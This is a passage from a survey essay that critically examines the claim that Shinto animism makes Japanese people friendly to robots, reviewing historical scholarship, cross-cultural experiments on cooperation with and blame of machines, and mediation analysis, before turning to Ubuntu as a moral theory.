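*Does Siri Have a Soul?* (Seymour and Van Kleek, 2020), by two computer scientists at Oxford, uses Shinto to criticise a product. The paper presents a design fiction, an account of an imaginary product meant to make people reconsider real ones, in the form of a manual for a voice assistant with two souls, like those that Shinto traditionally gives to kami. If the owner makes offerings, the assistant shows its harmonious soul, which learns the household's routines and trims the takeaway menu to suit the owner's diet. If neglected, it shows its wild soul. When asked to set an alarm for work, buy a kettle and get a dozen eggs if the shop has any, this soul sounds the alarm at three in the morning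 and orders twelve designer kettles.

The most welcome offering is personal data, and according to the manual, whatever the assistant does with it is the will of the kami. Seymour and Van Kleek conclude that commercial voice assistants are "not our friends", because nobody can trust Alexa without also trusting Amazon, whereas a customer may trust a shop assistant and distrust the shop. They suggest that makers stop presenting assistants as human and, for example, add audio effects to the voice. Their warning is an unexpected result of applying animism to machines, and it depends on a side of Shinto that supporters of the friendly-robot claim rarely mention.

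### Why a soul does not make a friend

Kureha divides techno-animism into three claims. The first is that Japanese people, unlike Westerners, have an animist and friendly attitude to artefacts. The second is that this difference comes from traditional, mostly religious, views of nature and animals. The third is that the Japanese attitude is better suited to a future society that people share with machines.

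Okuno treated seeing a soul in a machine and being friendly to it as a single attitude, but people can do either without the other. Someone who thumps a television because the picture is bad is treating it like a living thing, but not in a friendly way. Kureha also cites research on children who mistreated a robot out of curiosity, for fun or because somebody told them to, even though they thought of it as more like a person than a machine.

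The same separation appears in Japanese folklore. In the stories of the *tsukumogami*, tools used for many years acquire souls and turn into gods or monsters, and some of them put curses on people. The stories go back at least to the Muromachi period, between the fourteenth and sixteenth centuries, with earlier forms in a collection of tales from the Heian period. Their age is awkward for the theory, because Umesao, Okuno and Kitano all described spirits in artefacts as a later extension of an older belief about nature, yet the idea of tools with souls is centuries old. Anyone who cites the tsukumogami as ancestors of the friendly robot also has to explain why some of them curse people. Kureha suspects that the theory's supporters overlooked these stories because they were attached to the idea of a people living in harmony with nature.

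Supporters also do not say whether "the Japanese" include foreigners who live in Japan or the people of Okinawa and Hokkaido, whose cultures developed separately. Kitano contrasts Japan with the West, while Okuno contrasts East Asia with Western Europe. Supporters also mean different things by a soul. Umesao had gods in mind, and Okuno had something more like life or a mind. A person could believe that a god visits the television at New Year without thinking that the television has feelings.

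Kureha separates the two attitudes and finds some survey evidence that Japanese students are more willing than European or American students to say that objects can have souls. But Kureha finds little evidence that Japanese people are especially friendly to robots, which is the part of the theory that matters most to a robot company.

### The search for an ancient Shinto

Explanations based on Shinto assume that a belief has continued from the distant past to today's robot laboratories. Gygi points out that scholars know very little about early Shinto. The historian Toshio Kuroda called the idea of an original Japanese religion, free of Chinese and Buddhist influence, a "ghost image". Much of the modern picture comes from a group of Japanese writers and academics active between the 1970s and the 1990s, whom the scholar of religion Susumu Shimazono named the "spiritual intellectuals". One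 of them, Takeshi Umehara, described an "ancient Shinto" of tree spirits and equality among all beings, and dated it to the Jōmon period, which ended around 250 BC. Gygi regards most of this as speculation. Inken Prohl, another scholar of religion, reviewed these writings and concluded that the ancient Japanese were highly unlikely to have had a belief system usefully described as "animistic", because religion in Japan changed so much over time and varied so much by region.

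The friendly picture of Shinto also leaves out some of its history. Before and during the Second World War, the Japanese state used Shinto to promote worship of the emperor, and many progressive thinkers have avoided it since. Gygi cites a study of the earliest local records, which found that peaceful relations between people and gods came only after a violent period in which people had to pacify the gods.

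The other historical objection is that Japanese people's treatment of their forests doesn't fit Okuno's assumption that people in East Asia once lived on friendly terms with plants and animals and later extended the friendship to machines. According to the historian Conrad Totman, whose work Kureha uses, heavy logging brought Japan's forests to a crisis twice before the country industrialised, in ancient times and in the early modern period. The forests survived the later crisis because the shogunate and the villages restricted felling and planted trees, which Totman thinks they did more for practical reasons than out of love of nature. Another historian, Katsutaka Hōjō, argues that treeless landscapes were widespread until modern times. He thinks people forgot them after the war, when large cedar plantations and the emptying of the countryside allowed people to picture villages as green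 and wooded.

This evidence casts more doubt on a traditional Japanese friendliness towards nature than on a belief in spirits. A woodcutter can believe that a tree has a spirit, apologise to it and cut it down. The historian of religion Ikuo Nakamura makes a similar point about memorial services for whales, which writers often cite as proof of harmony between people and animals. He traces the services to awe and fear of the animals rather than kindness. Japanese people may well have inherited ideas about souls in things, but if they did not inherit a general friendliness towards nature, such friendliness cannot explain why they would like robots.

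### Ceremonies with ordinary explanations

Several examples often cited for the theory look different when examined closely. One is a robot that recited prayers at a cemetery in Yokohama. Jensen and Blok took it from Geraci, who had taken it from a 1993 article in *Colors* magazine called "Buddhist Monk Machine". Gygi complains that the Buddhist machine became evidence about Shinto as the example was passed on. Ben Hills, an Australian journalist, had interviewed the robot's designer and the curator of its chapel. They told him that they did not want to put living priests out of business, but that the robot "never forgets an anniversary", made no mistakes and cost mourners nothing. Gygi accepts that a money-saving device may also have religious meaning, as many things in Buddhism do. But nobody in the interview gave the robot's spirit as a reason for building it.

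Factories held ceremonies too. A passage quoted in *Robots, rice, kami in Japan* (2022) describes the robotics pioneer Joseph Engelberger's visit to a rural factory, where he saw a Shinto ritual for two new industrial robots. The firm's thirty-two employees attended in freshly cleaned suits. According to the same passage, Shinto priests regularly consecrate buildings and industrial machinery, so the robots received roughly the same treatment as a new building.

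According to Geraci, many factories consecrated their robots in the early 1980s and stopped when the robots became too numerous and lost their novelty. Gygi uses this against Geraci, arguing that if robots were sacred because everything is sacred, they would not lose their sanctity when a factory bought more of them. A defender of Geraci could reply that busy people let rituals lapse without giving up the beliefs behind them, but that would make the ceremonies poor evidence in either direction. People elsewhere break champagne bottles over the bows of new ships, and few observers take this as a sign that they believe the ships are alive.

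### How things come to seem alive

Gygi argues that when objects seem alive to people in Japan, the cause is particular techniques and encounters, not a belief that everything is already alive. He calls these a "technology of animation". Japan has a long history of such techniques. Makers of Buddhist statues inserted crystal eyes so that the statue could return a worshipper's gaze, and priests held an "eye-opening" ceremony, after which worshippers regarded the Buddha as really present. Some temples keep a statue permanently hidden, which adds to its power.

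Even so, worshippers do not expect a statue to move. In a story from 1082, a priest named Eikan was walking around an altar in prayer when the statue of Amida Buddha came down and joined him. Eikan stopped in astonishment, and the statue looked back over its shoulder and told him he was slow. The story makes sense only if people at the time thought, as people do now, that statues normally stay where they are.

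Gygi places the ways things come to seem alive on two scales. The first runs from objects that feel like part of the user's body, such as a calligrapher's brush that moves as if alive in skilled hands, to objects that seem closed and unknowable, such as a hidden Buddha. The second runs from docile objects to recalcitrant ones. A car that starts every morning seems like an ordinary object, but when it breaks down, its driver may feel that it did so out of spite.

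His best example comes from the anthropologist Akinori Kubo, who spent time with AIBO owners. At a meeting in a community centre, an AIBO walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around and pushed its head through the paper. The owner ran over and freed it while the other owners laughed and worried. The developers would have blamed a sensor that failed to register the paper as an obstacle, but the owner put it down to the dog's mischievous and reckless character. Kubo thinks that without the owner's quick rescue the same event would have looked like a malfunction. In another case, AIBOs seemed to dislike some people because they ignored their requests to shake hands, when in fact the pitch of those people's voices did not trigger the voice recognition. In both cases the dog seemed to have a personality because it failed to do what people expected. According to White and Katsuno, Sony's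 engineers had prepared for something like this by adapting Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics so that an AIBO would sometimes say nasty things to its owner.

Some people liked robots for the opposite reason, that there was nobody inside. At one event, a disabled visitor wept with joy because ASUNA, a lifelike android, kept looking at them steadily. The visitor said that other people's glances made them wonder what those people were thinking, but that the android had no hidden judgements. A Japanese friend of Gygi's felt "healed" by a dance show with small robots that kept falling over. He said the robots were cuter than children or animals because they had no ego and asked nothing of anyone.

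This account explains the factory ceremonies better than techno-animism does. If objects come to seem alive through surprise and special attention, a new robot should impress people more than the fortieth one. The account also leaves a role for culture, since a priest can hold a funeral for a robot dog more easily in a country that already holds them for needles. But Gygi relies on a few incidents among enthusiasts, and nearly any case can be fitted onto two scales after the event. A fair test would compare how people in Japan and elsewhere respond to an obedient robot and an unpredictable one. Techno-animism predicts that Japanese users would warm to both more than other users would. On Gygi's account, the robot's behaviour and the setting should explain most of the difference in how users respond.

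### Whether the attitude suits a society shared with machines

Okuno claimed that techno-animism would help with terrorism, war, the excessive pursuit of efficiency and environmental damage, all of which he saw as symptoms of a gap between humans and machines. Kureha finds this far too simple, since growing fond of a weapon, for example, is unlikely to prevent a war.

Easier acceptance is a more plausible benefit. Japanese industry brought in robots in the 1980s without much fear of unemployment, and some writers attributed this to the workers' habit of naming the robots. But many of those workers also expected to keep their jobs for life, which the robotics engineer Shin Nakayama gives as one reason for the lack of fear. If he is right, workers without that security may resist robots whatever they believe about souls. A second possible benefit is preventing attacks like the one in Philadelphia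 in 2015, in which hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot from Canada, lost its head and arms. People who see life in robots might not attack them, but the children who mistreated a robot they thought of as humanlike are evidence against this.

Kitano's prediction about guidelines has not held up well either. Almost twenty years later, Murakami (2025), in *Kijin Ba's Rinri and Social Responsibility*, warns that Japan's future as a "robot superpower" is in danger because the country has no ethical code of conduct for robots. The belief in spirits may have made such rules easier to write, but it has not been enough to produce them.

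Praise for Japanese attitudes to robots can also serve political ends. Gygi and Kureha both draw on research showing that the Japanese government and industry promoted the country's special relationship with robots, partly to sell robots and partly to improve Japan's image abroad. Hirofumi Katsuno, who later studied the AIBO services with White, describes this as nation-branding. Gygi finds it ironic that foreign commentators, who in the 1980s used the industrial robot as a metaphor for supposedly rule-bound Japanese people, were describing them as friendly animists thirty years later.

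The most serious political criticism is that Japan welcomes robots in place of immigrants. In the city of Nanto, officials gave a family register to Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, and listed its developer as the "father". Foreigners who have lived in Japan for decades cannot have such a register unless they become citizens. Kureha reports that Robertson sees this as a tendency to give special treatment to whatever counts as Japanese, human or robot, and that she links the policy of introducing familiar robots to the refusal to admit immigrants. Gygi adds that in 2012 Prime Minister Shinzō Abe pledged 2.39 billion yen (about $21 million) for nursing-care robots, and that these robots, if successful, could replace the mainly Filipino nurses who look after many old people.

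The family register is a striking symbol, but it doesn't show that anyone kept foreign nurses out because of a belief in spirits. And $21 million isn't much money for replacing a workforce. A government that wanted less immigration could fund care robots without appealing to Shinto. The theory might still help such a government by making a disputed choice about who should care for old people look like a natural expression of national character.

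The evidence on gender is more direct. According to MIT's *Posthuman Sexism in Japan*, Robertson showed that Japanese roboticists assign genders to their humanoids based on rigid assumptions about male and female roles. In *Gendering Robots*, a lecture summary, she says that advanced technology can reinforce conservative ideas about gender, ethnic nationalism and the "traditional" family. Kureha repeats Robertson's observation that engineers in the laboratories often cut her off when she raised the subject of women's work, saying that this was a Western way of thinking. A contrast between Japan and the West that began as praise for Japanese culture was helping them avoid a question about Japanese women. Robertson has an unusual role in this debate because she wrote some of the most quoted statements of the Shinto explanation and also did much of the research on what such talk conceals.

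The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that makers deceive users when they build robots that appear to care about them. Kureha thinks this goes too far, because many people who treat a robot as if it had a mind are playing along, as a theatre audience does, and will deny that it has one when asked. But some people are deceived, and children and people with dementia are probably the most likely to be. A company could exploit their attachment by claiming that the robot has needs which cost money to meet. Seymour and Van Kleek raise the same worry about a robot that professes love and then asks its owner to buy it brothers and sisters. One of a set of British principles for robotics is therefore that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, and praising people for seeing souls in machines works against that aim.

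Kureha's advice to Japanese roboticists appeals to their self-interest. Critics will probably say that robots damage people's minds, and the evidence for this is currently thin. Engineers who have spent years promoting a theory without good evidence will find it hard to ask their critics for better evidence.

### Defending the idea without the history

Defenders can drop the claim about ancient religion and still argue that animism is a useful idea. Designers take ideas from novels, insects and dreams, and a novel doesn't have to be true to be useful to them. Seymour and Van Kleek's warning about trusting Amazon would be just as sound if the wild soul had been invented last year. Jensen and Blok can likewise say that Shinto helped them question a European way of dividing the world, whatever villagers in the Jōmon period believed.

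A defender can add that invented traditions become real when people practise them. Kureha agrees that people often create culture, and suggests that Japanese society has been creating its image as a friend of robots. Gray (2026), in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, studied people who are doing this now. Researchers and company founders told Gray about spirits in things, Buddhist compassion and friendly robots in cartoons. Gray treats these remarks as a "cultural vocabulary" that people use to explain and justify their work. Gray also objects that earlier scholars paid more attention to critiquing such talk than to what people were building with it.

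Their projects include Robot Friendly, a scheme begun in 2020 that gives a blue sticker to shops and cafés where customers may bring their robots. It deals with practical questions, such as whether other customers will mind and where the robot can sit. The scheme's ambassador, an older man in Tokyo, lives with his wife and a small furry robot named Sakura. He told Gray he could not imagine life without her. When asked whether she has a heart, he said he feels one, but that it is "created by the computer". He seems to know exactly what Sakura is, and the sticker is useful to him whether or not his ancestors held animist beliefs.

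This defence works for design. A company that took the AIBO services seriously might promise repairs for longer, or plan what should happen to a companion robot and its data when the product is discontinued. The makers of Jibo, a home robot, had it give a farewell speech before they switched off its servers. Owners may have preferred that the servers stay on, so a company would still have to ask its customers whether any of these measures helped.

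Accepting this defence also means giving up the claim that animism makes Japan friendly to robots. If animism is a source of design ideas, a designer in Toronto can use it as well as one in Osaka. Neither can assume that Japanese customers will like the result or need less protection from a machine that simulates affection. A care home in Osaka that wants to give a robot seal to a woman with dementia still has to find out whether she likes it, whether she thinks it is alive, and whether she would prefer a visit from a nurse.

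## Experiments on culture and how people treat machines

For more than twenty years, researchers have compared how people in different countries respond to machines, most often in Japan and the United States. The results depend on what the researchers measure. Questionnaires do not show that Japanese people are consistently fonder of robots than other people. In one experiment with real money, however, Japanese participants took advantage of a cooperative machine much less often than Americans did. Writers often attribute such differences to animism, but few studies have tested that explanation.

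### What people say about robots

*Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots. One of the best known is a 2007 survey by Bartneck and colleagues, in which 467 people from seven countries completed the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale questionnaire. Americans were the most favourable towards robots, and the Japanese were less favourable than their reputation suggested. Some participants came from online communities for the robot dog AIBO, and its owners were more favourable than other people whatever their nationality. The national samples were small and uneven, with 135 Japanese but only 21 Mexicans, so the ranking of countries is weak evidence. Still, the survey counts against the idea that Japanese people like robots so much that any survey would show it.

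In 2009 MacDorman and colleagues compared 479 American and 231 Japanese university staff. On a questionnaire, the Japanese were more favourable to robots. The researchers also used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into pairs of categories. Faster sorting is taken as a sign that people link the paired categories. Kureha reports that this test found no difference between the countries, but Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, report that both groups linked robots with weapons more than they linked humans with weapons, and that the Americans did so slightly more strongly.

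MacDorman and colleagues suspected that some participants wanted to seem fonder of robots than they were. Kureha adds that people in Japan may be under more pressure to speak well of robots, which is plausible because the country's government and industry have promoted robots for decades. But psychologists have questioned whether implicit tests measure what they are supposed to measure, and university staff are not typical of either country's population.

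Other surveys have also given mixed results. In 2008 Nomura and colleagues found that Korean and American students had stronger images of robots, both good and bad, than Japanese students did. A 2014 comparison by Haring and colleagues found Japanese and European students about equally favourable towards robots. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* notes that most studies of Japanese samples found negative attitudes on only one part of the Negative Attitudes scale, and a different part each time. If Japanese people shared a settled attitude to robots, the same part should have stood out more often.

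Humanlike robots may be an exception. Kureha cites two studies in which Japanese participants liked them more than Europeans did, but in a third, Americans felt more comfortable with them than Japanese people did. Even a reliable preference for humanlike robots alone would be hard to explain by techno-animism, which is supposed to cover cars and telephones too.

### Robots with local manners

Designers need to know whether people respond better to a robot that follows their own customs, and national averages are of limited use for this. Lim and colleagues found mixed evidence on the question. In one experiment, 320 Chinese and American students worked in pairs with a robot that gave advice either explicitly or implicitly. Students were more likely to follow the advice when it came in the style usual in their own country, implicit for the Chinese and explicit for the Americans. But the Chinese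 students followed the advice less often than the Americans in either style, and had a lower opinion of robots generally.

In another study, Egyptians preferred a robot that spoke Arabic and greeted them in the Egyptian way, and Japanese participants preferred one that spoke Japanese and followed Japanese custom. The same research group then had 20 Dutch people hold video calls with a German-speaking robot and a Japanese-speaking one. They strongly preferred the German-speaking robot, which Lim and colleagues take as evidence that cultural closeness matters even when the match isn't exact. A simpler explanation is that Dutch people can follow some German. The reason participants gave most often was that they could understand the robot (46%), followed by familiarity (27%). The study doesn't show that they wanted a robot that shared their values.

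Two smaller studies found little benefit from matching a robot to people's culture. In Doha, researchers gave a robot receptionist Arab or American looks and manners and tested it on 30 native speakers of Arabic or American English. They found no sign that people preferred the robot that resembled them. In the other study, 12 Arab participants placed robots closer to themselves than 12 Germans did. But when the robots later talked to them from those distances, the study found no strong evidence that people preferred their own group's typical distance. People's choices when arranging a scene may not matter much to them during a conversation.

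With groups this small, a few unusual people can create an effect or hide one. The smallest study in the review compared one Japanese person with one Chinese person, measuring brain activity while a robot made a Japanese greeting. Lim and colleagues conclude that matching helps in some situations. They doubt that robots need it for ordinary physical tasks, because people get used to unfamiliar manners in machines, as they do in other people. Most of this research measured preferences, ratings or compliance rather than benefits to users.

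### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Economic games avoid some of the problems of questionnaires because participants lose money if they act generously. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared the choices of 600 people in Japan, recruited in the summer of 2021, with those of 604 people from an earlier American study. Each participant played one round of one game, knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI agent.

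In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can cooperate, so that each gets 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose at the same time. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Against a defector, for example, a player gets 30 points for defecting and none for cooperating. The researchers programmed the AI agent to cooperate as often as human players had in the same role.

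| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

The second player's choice in the Trust game is the most informative, because that player already knows the partner has cooperated and has no reason to defect in self-defence. In this role, Americans cooperated with a human partner 75% of the time and with an AI 34% of the time. The drop in Japan was much smaller, from 66% to 56%. Karpus and colleagues call this greater readiness to take advantage of a cooperative machine "algorithm exploitation". People in both countries readily trusted the machine when they moved first, so the Americans' exploitation of it did not come from expecting machines to behave badly.

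Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that Japanese participants would exploit machines too, though perhaps less than Americans, but the results did not confirm this. When the researchers combined the second players with those in the Prisoner's Dilemma who expected their partner to cooperate, 69% of the Japanese cooperated with humans and 61% with AI agents, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

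The paper's summary describes exploitation of machines as "absent in Japan", but this result doesn't support so strong a claim. The researchers calculated that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size in Japan if one existed, so the failed prediction leaves the question open. There is better evidence that the gap is *smaller* in Japan than in the United States. That difference was clear in the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, there was a difference in the same direction among players who expected cooperation, but it could easily have been chance.

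After each game, players rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Those who had exploited an AI agent reported average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5, while Japanese players felt about equally guilty whether they had exploited a human or an AI agent. *Philosophy*, a press release from Karpus's university, LMU, says the researchers suggest that guilt explains the difference in behaviour. It may, but players reported their feelings after they had acted and seen the outcome. The comparison also leaves out everyone who cooperated, including anyone who did so to avoid feeling guilty. Karpus and colleagues say in the paper that the link is only a correlation.

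The press release also quotes Karpus's conjecture that driverless taxis might become common in Tokyo long before New York. Drivers who expect a taxi to give way could push in front of it, and if Americans do this more often, the taxis will be slower in the US. But the AI agent in the games earned points that benefited nobody, whereas a taxi has a passenger. Karpus and colleagues cite research showing that people share more with a computer when they know its winnings go to a human. American drivers may therefore treat an occupied taxi better than American players treated the agent.

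The size of the gap also depends on the machine. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) found that agents built on large language models could overcome the "machine penalty", the usual drop in cooperation with machines. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that in groups of people and AI agents, cooperation depends on how members behave rather than on which of them are human. The agent in the Trust game made one choice and did not communicate with participants. Karpus and colleagues collected their Japanese data more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, when few participants would have talked with a machine that could make an argument. The difference between the two countries could be larger or smaller with today's systems.

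### Blame, and a face like one's own

If Japanese people simply treated machines as they treat humans, they would hold both to the same moral standards. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) tested this with a story about a coal mine. A train with no brakes is about to kill four miners. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one miner instead. Participants said whether switching the train was permissible, then learned what the repairman or robot had done and rated how much blame he or it deserved. The first experiment compared answers from 503 people in Japan with earlier American results. The second ran a slightly different version in both countries at the same time.

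In both countries, people blamed a robot more than a human for failing to switch the train. Komatsu and colleagues had expected this because they think blame depends on mental processes that vary little between cultures. For example, people may find it easier to imagine and forgive a human's reluctance to kill than a robot's.

The countries differed in how many people refused to judge the robot at all, either because they thought it was only a machine or because they held its designers responsible. In the first experiment, 16.3% of the Japanese participants who read about the robot refused to judge it, compared with an average of 32% in three earlier American studies. This fits the idea that people in Japan are more willing to treat a robot as a moral agent. But they also blamed the robot more than the man, so treating it as a moral agent did not make them kinder to it. Kureha's distinction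 between seeing a soul in a machine and being friendly to it applies here too. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu did not find the extra blame for robots, but its methods differed enough to make the two studies hard to compare.

De Melo and Terada (2019) also found that participants in both Japan and the United States tended to cooperate less with machines than with humans, but that this bias shrank when the machine had a virtual face of the participant's own ethnicity. The bias among Japanese participants is another reason to doubt that the machine penalty is absent in Japan. The effect of the face suggests that people cooperate more with machines that seem to belong to their group, an explanation that doesn't require any belief in spirits. A company could use this effect to serve customers better or to get them to lower their guard.

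### Companion chatbots

Folk, Wu and Heine extended this research to chatbots in *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots* (2025), which reports two studies with 1,659 participants in total. Overall, East Asian participants were more open than Western ones to chatbots as companions. However, the two groups in the first study did not differ in animism. In the second, Chinese participants were more favourable to chatbots than Japanese participants, and some of the predicted differences between Japan and the United States did not appear.

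These details are hard to reconcile with techno-animism. The theory treats Japan as the clearest case of a friendly attitude to machines, so it doesn't explain why Chinese participants would be more favourable than Japanese ones. A defender could reply that China has animist traditions of its own, but would then have to give up the claim that Japan is special. A defender could also say that chatbots are a poor test of a theory about objects because they have no bodies. That may be right, but then the overall result about chatbots can't be used to support the theory either.

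According to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, the participants responded to imagined situations and did not talk to a chatbot. People often misjudge how they will feel about something they haven't tried. Many people in both regions have since had long conversations with chatbots, so researchers could now compare how actual users feel.

### Does animism explain the differences?

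Several things must be true for animism to explain these results. People in two countries must treat machines differently, and they must also differ in animism. Animism must then affect how a person treats machines, by enough to account for a good part of the difference between the countries. The Trust game supports the first condition for Japan and the United States, and the surveys Kureha cites of students' beliefs about souls in objects give some support to the second. There is much less evidence that animism affects how people treat machines, or that the effect is large enough.

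Some papers assume that animism explains differences between cultures. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* found that Chinese participants saw a service robot as more humanlike than American participants did. It attributes this to stronger animism in China, citing earlier cross-cultural studies. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* hypothesizes that Korea and Japan differ in animism from Germany and the United States, and predicts that anthropomorphism will relate to other beliefs differently in the two regions. Finding this would be consistent with the hypothesis, but equally consistent with explanations based on other differences between the regions.

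Karpus and colleagues did not measure animism either, and they defined culture as country of residence. The difference between the countries in the Trust game did not shrink when they adjusted for how religious participants said they were, along with age, gender and experience of game theory or economics. This is only weak evidence against a religious explanation, because someone in Japan might hang a sacred ornament on the car at New Year and still say that they are not religious.

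Yam and colleagues offer the fullest version of the cultural explanation. They argue that early societies in both East and West were probably animist, but that the two diverged over the last 3,000 years. Buddhism and Shinto kept emphasising that humans live alongside other spirits, while Western religion and philosophy came to treat humans as unique. In their account, people who see humans as unique will tend to see machines as outsiders, and a clever machine threatens their special status as well as their jobs. They also include exposure to machines, in the media and in daily life, as part of the explanation.

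The framework is useful because it proposes testable steps, though Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of them remain untested. Its account of Shinto also relies partly on Geraci's view that robots fit naturally into a sacred world, a claim that the historical evidence hardly supports. To show that old beliefs can still shape behaviour after people stop holding them, Yam and colleagues cite research linking regional differences in thinking style within China to whether people there farmed rice or wheat. This research makes their argument possible, but it is not evidence about Shinto's legacy.

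### Exposure, television and translation

Familiarity with robots could produce differences between countries even if religion had no effect. Yam and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese students who had seen a real robot disliked robots less than those who hadn't. Lim and colleagues describe a French and Japanese study in which longer exposure was associated with more favourable attitudes in both groups. But people in Japan may not encounter more robots in person. Haring and colleagues found that Japanese students had seen more robots in the media than European students had, but had less personal contact with them.

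Exposure also has a weakness as an explanation, because writers use it to explain opposite results. They cite familiarity when people in a country with many robots like them, but when people there don't, as in the 2007 survey, they say those people have learned what robots can't do. Both explanations may be true, but of different people. To test the idea, researchers would need to ask people what their encounters with robots were like and predict in advance which encounters would make them more favourable.

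Japanese children grow up with Doraemon, a helpful robot cat, while Hollywood has produced the Terminator. Yam and colleagues think that animist beliefs probably encouraged the friendly stories, in which case the stories would be part of the animist explanation rather than an alternative to it. But they also note that the Japanese government has promoted social robots because the population is ageing and shrinking. That reason does not depend on animist beliefs. For chatbots, PsyPost reports that greater exposure in East Asia might contribute to acceptance but did not fully account for the differences. The remaining differences are not necessarily due to animism.

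Translation may matter more than researchers assume. In the American version of the Trust game, the instructions described the AI as "being developed to be sensitive to outcomes of its decisions" in a similar way to humans, for example by being aware of the points each player could earn. The Japanese version used *ki ni suru*, which can mean to care or worry. It also stated as fact that the AI was aware of the possible bonuses and understood that the outcome depended on both players. The AI therefore sounded a little more like a person in the Japanese version, and some Japanese participants may have treated it better for that reason. The researchers checked key passages by translating them back into English with Google Translate, which might not reveal a difference in tone.

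Sampling is another problem. Karpus and colleagues recruited their Japanese players through an online job site, and 69% of them were men. The American sample was broadly similar in the recorded characteristics, but the groups may have differed in others, such as how quickly they clicked through the task. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* refers to the theory that people cooperate by habit unless they have a reason to stop and think. If the Japanese players thought less about their partner being a machine, they would have treated it more like a human without believing anything unusual about it.

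Countries also differ in how much people cooperate with strangers in general. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, measured this in 125 nationally representative samples with more than 50,000 participants, and found more cooperation in countries with higher incomes and longer lives. Researchers who measure only how people treat machines could mistake this general difference for a difference in attitudes to machines. Karpus and colleagues avoided this problem by including human partners.

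Some of the remaining explanations could account for a real cultural difference in how people treat machines without involving animism. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people in Japan may care more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or may be more likely to think of a human who stands to gain or lose from the machine's performance. Komatsu and colleagues discuss relational mobility, meaning how freely people in a society change their friends and partners. An earlier study used it to explain why Japanese people are more reluctant to sacrifice one person to save several.

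### What mediation analysis can and cannot show

Researchers who measure animism often use mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of a difference between groups is explained by a third factor. Suppose that people in Osaka rate a companion robot one point higher on a seven-point scale than people in Toronto do, and score half a point higher on a questionnaire about animism. Among people in the same city, each extra point of animism goes with a rating 0.8 points higher. The indirect effect, the part of the difference explained by animism, is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points. The other 0.6 points are the direct effect, which covers everything else. In symbols, *c* = *c′* + *ab*, where *c* is the total difference, *c′* the direct effect, *a* the difference in animism between the cities, and *b* the link between animism and ratings within each city.

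If two groups do not differ in animism, *a* and the indirect effect are both zero, however strongly animism is linked to attitudes within each group. The first study by Folk, Wu and Heine found no such difference, so animism, at least as they measured it, could not explain why their East Asian participants were more open to chatbots. A defender of techno-animism would have to argue that the questionnaire missed the kind of animism that affects how people treat machines.

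An indirect effect above zero does not show what caused what. Most such studies are cross-sectional, so they measure everything at one time. The results would look the same if enjoying conversations with a robot led people to think that objects can have souls, rather than the reverse. A third factor may also affect both answers. For example, people who grew up reading stories about robots might be both more animist and fonder of machines, in which case *b* is partly the effect of the stories. Adjusting for the stories would help, but researchers can only adjust for things they have thought of and measured.

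Overlapping questions can also create a link between animism and attitudes to robots. If the animism questionnaire asks whether machines can have feelings, and the attitude questionnaire asks whether a robot could be a good friend, some of the agreement between them arises because the questions are nearly the same. Related factors such as animism, anthropomorphism and exposure can also each show an indirect effect when tested alone, so each may look like the explanation.

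Researchers could strengthen these designs by measuring animism weeks before people meet a machine, or by checking whether Japanese people who believe that objects have souls exploit machines less than Japanese people who don't. That comparison would hold constant most of what separates Japan from the United States, although believers and non-believers will differ in other ways too. The translation question is easier to settle because researchers can assign wording at random. They could repeat the Trust game in both countries, telling half of each group that the AI cares about results and the other half that it calculates them. If the more human description raised cooperation in both countries, part of the gap between Japan and the United States could be due to the instructions.

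## Ubuntu as a moral theory

Ubuntu is mainly a view about how people ought to treat one another, so experiments cannot show whether it is right, though they can show whether a belief in spirits changes how people treat machines. Philosophers have argued about Ubuntu, and about African ideas of personhood more widely, since at least the 1980s. They disagree about what it requires, how much of it is old and whether anyone can live by it in a modern city.

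### Two readings of the maxim

The saying "a person is a person through other persons" is puzzling in English because "person" changes its meaning partway through. Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher who works in South Africa, separates two readings in a chapter of *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (Ukpokolo, 2017). The first is about what persons are. A child learns to speak, reason and think of herself as somebody from the people who raise her, and some philosophers add that no self exists apart from such relationships. The second is that people become good persons by supporting others. Desmond Tutu, the South African archbishop, explained that *u nobuntu*, "so-and-so has ubuntu", is high praise for someone generous, hospitable and compassionate.

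Speakers of Akan, in Ghana, use their word for a person in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, they may say that someone wicked or ungenerous is not a person, and that someone admirable is a real person.

The moral reading doesn't follow from the other one, though the two are easily confused. A man can owe his language and upbringing to a village and still cheat it. The conclusion that he ought not to requires a further premise, such as that relationships are valuable in themselves. Much of the philosophical work on Ubuntu is an attempt to supply that premise.

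### Whether a community can make someone a person

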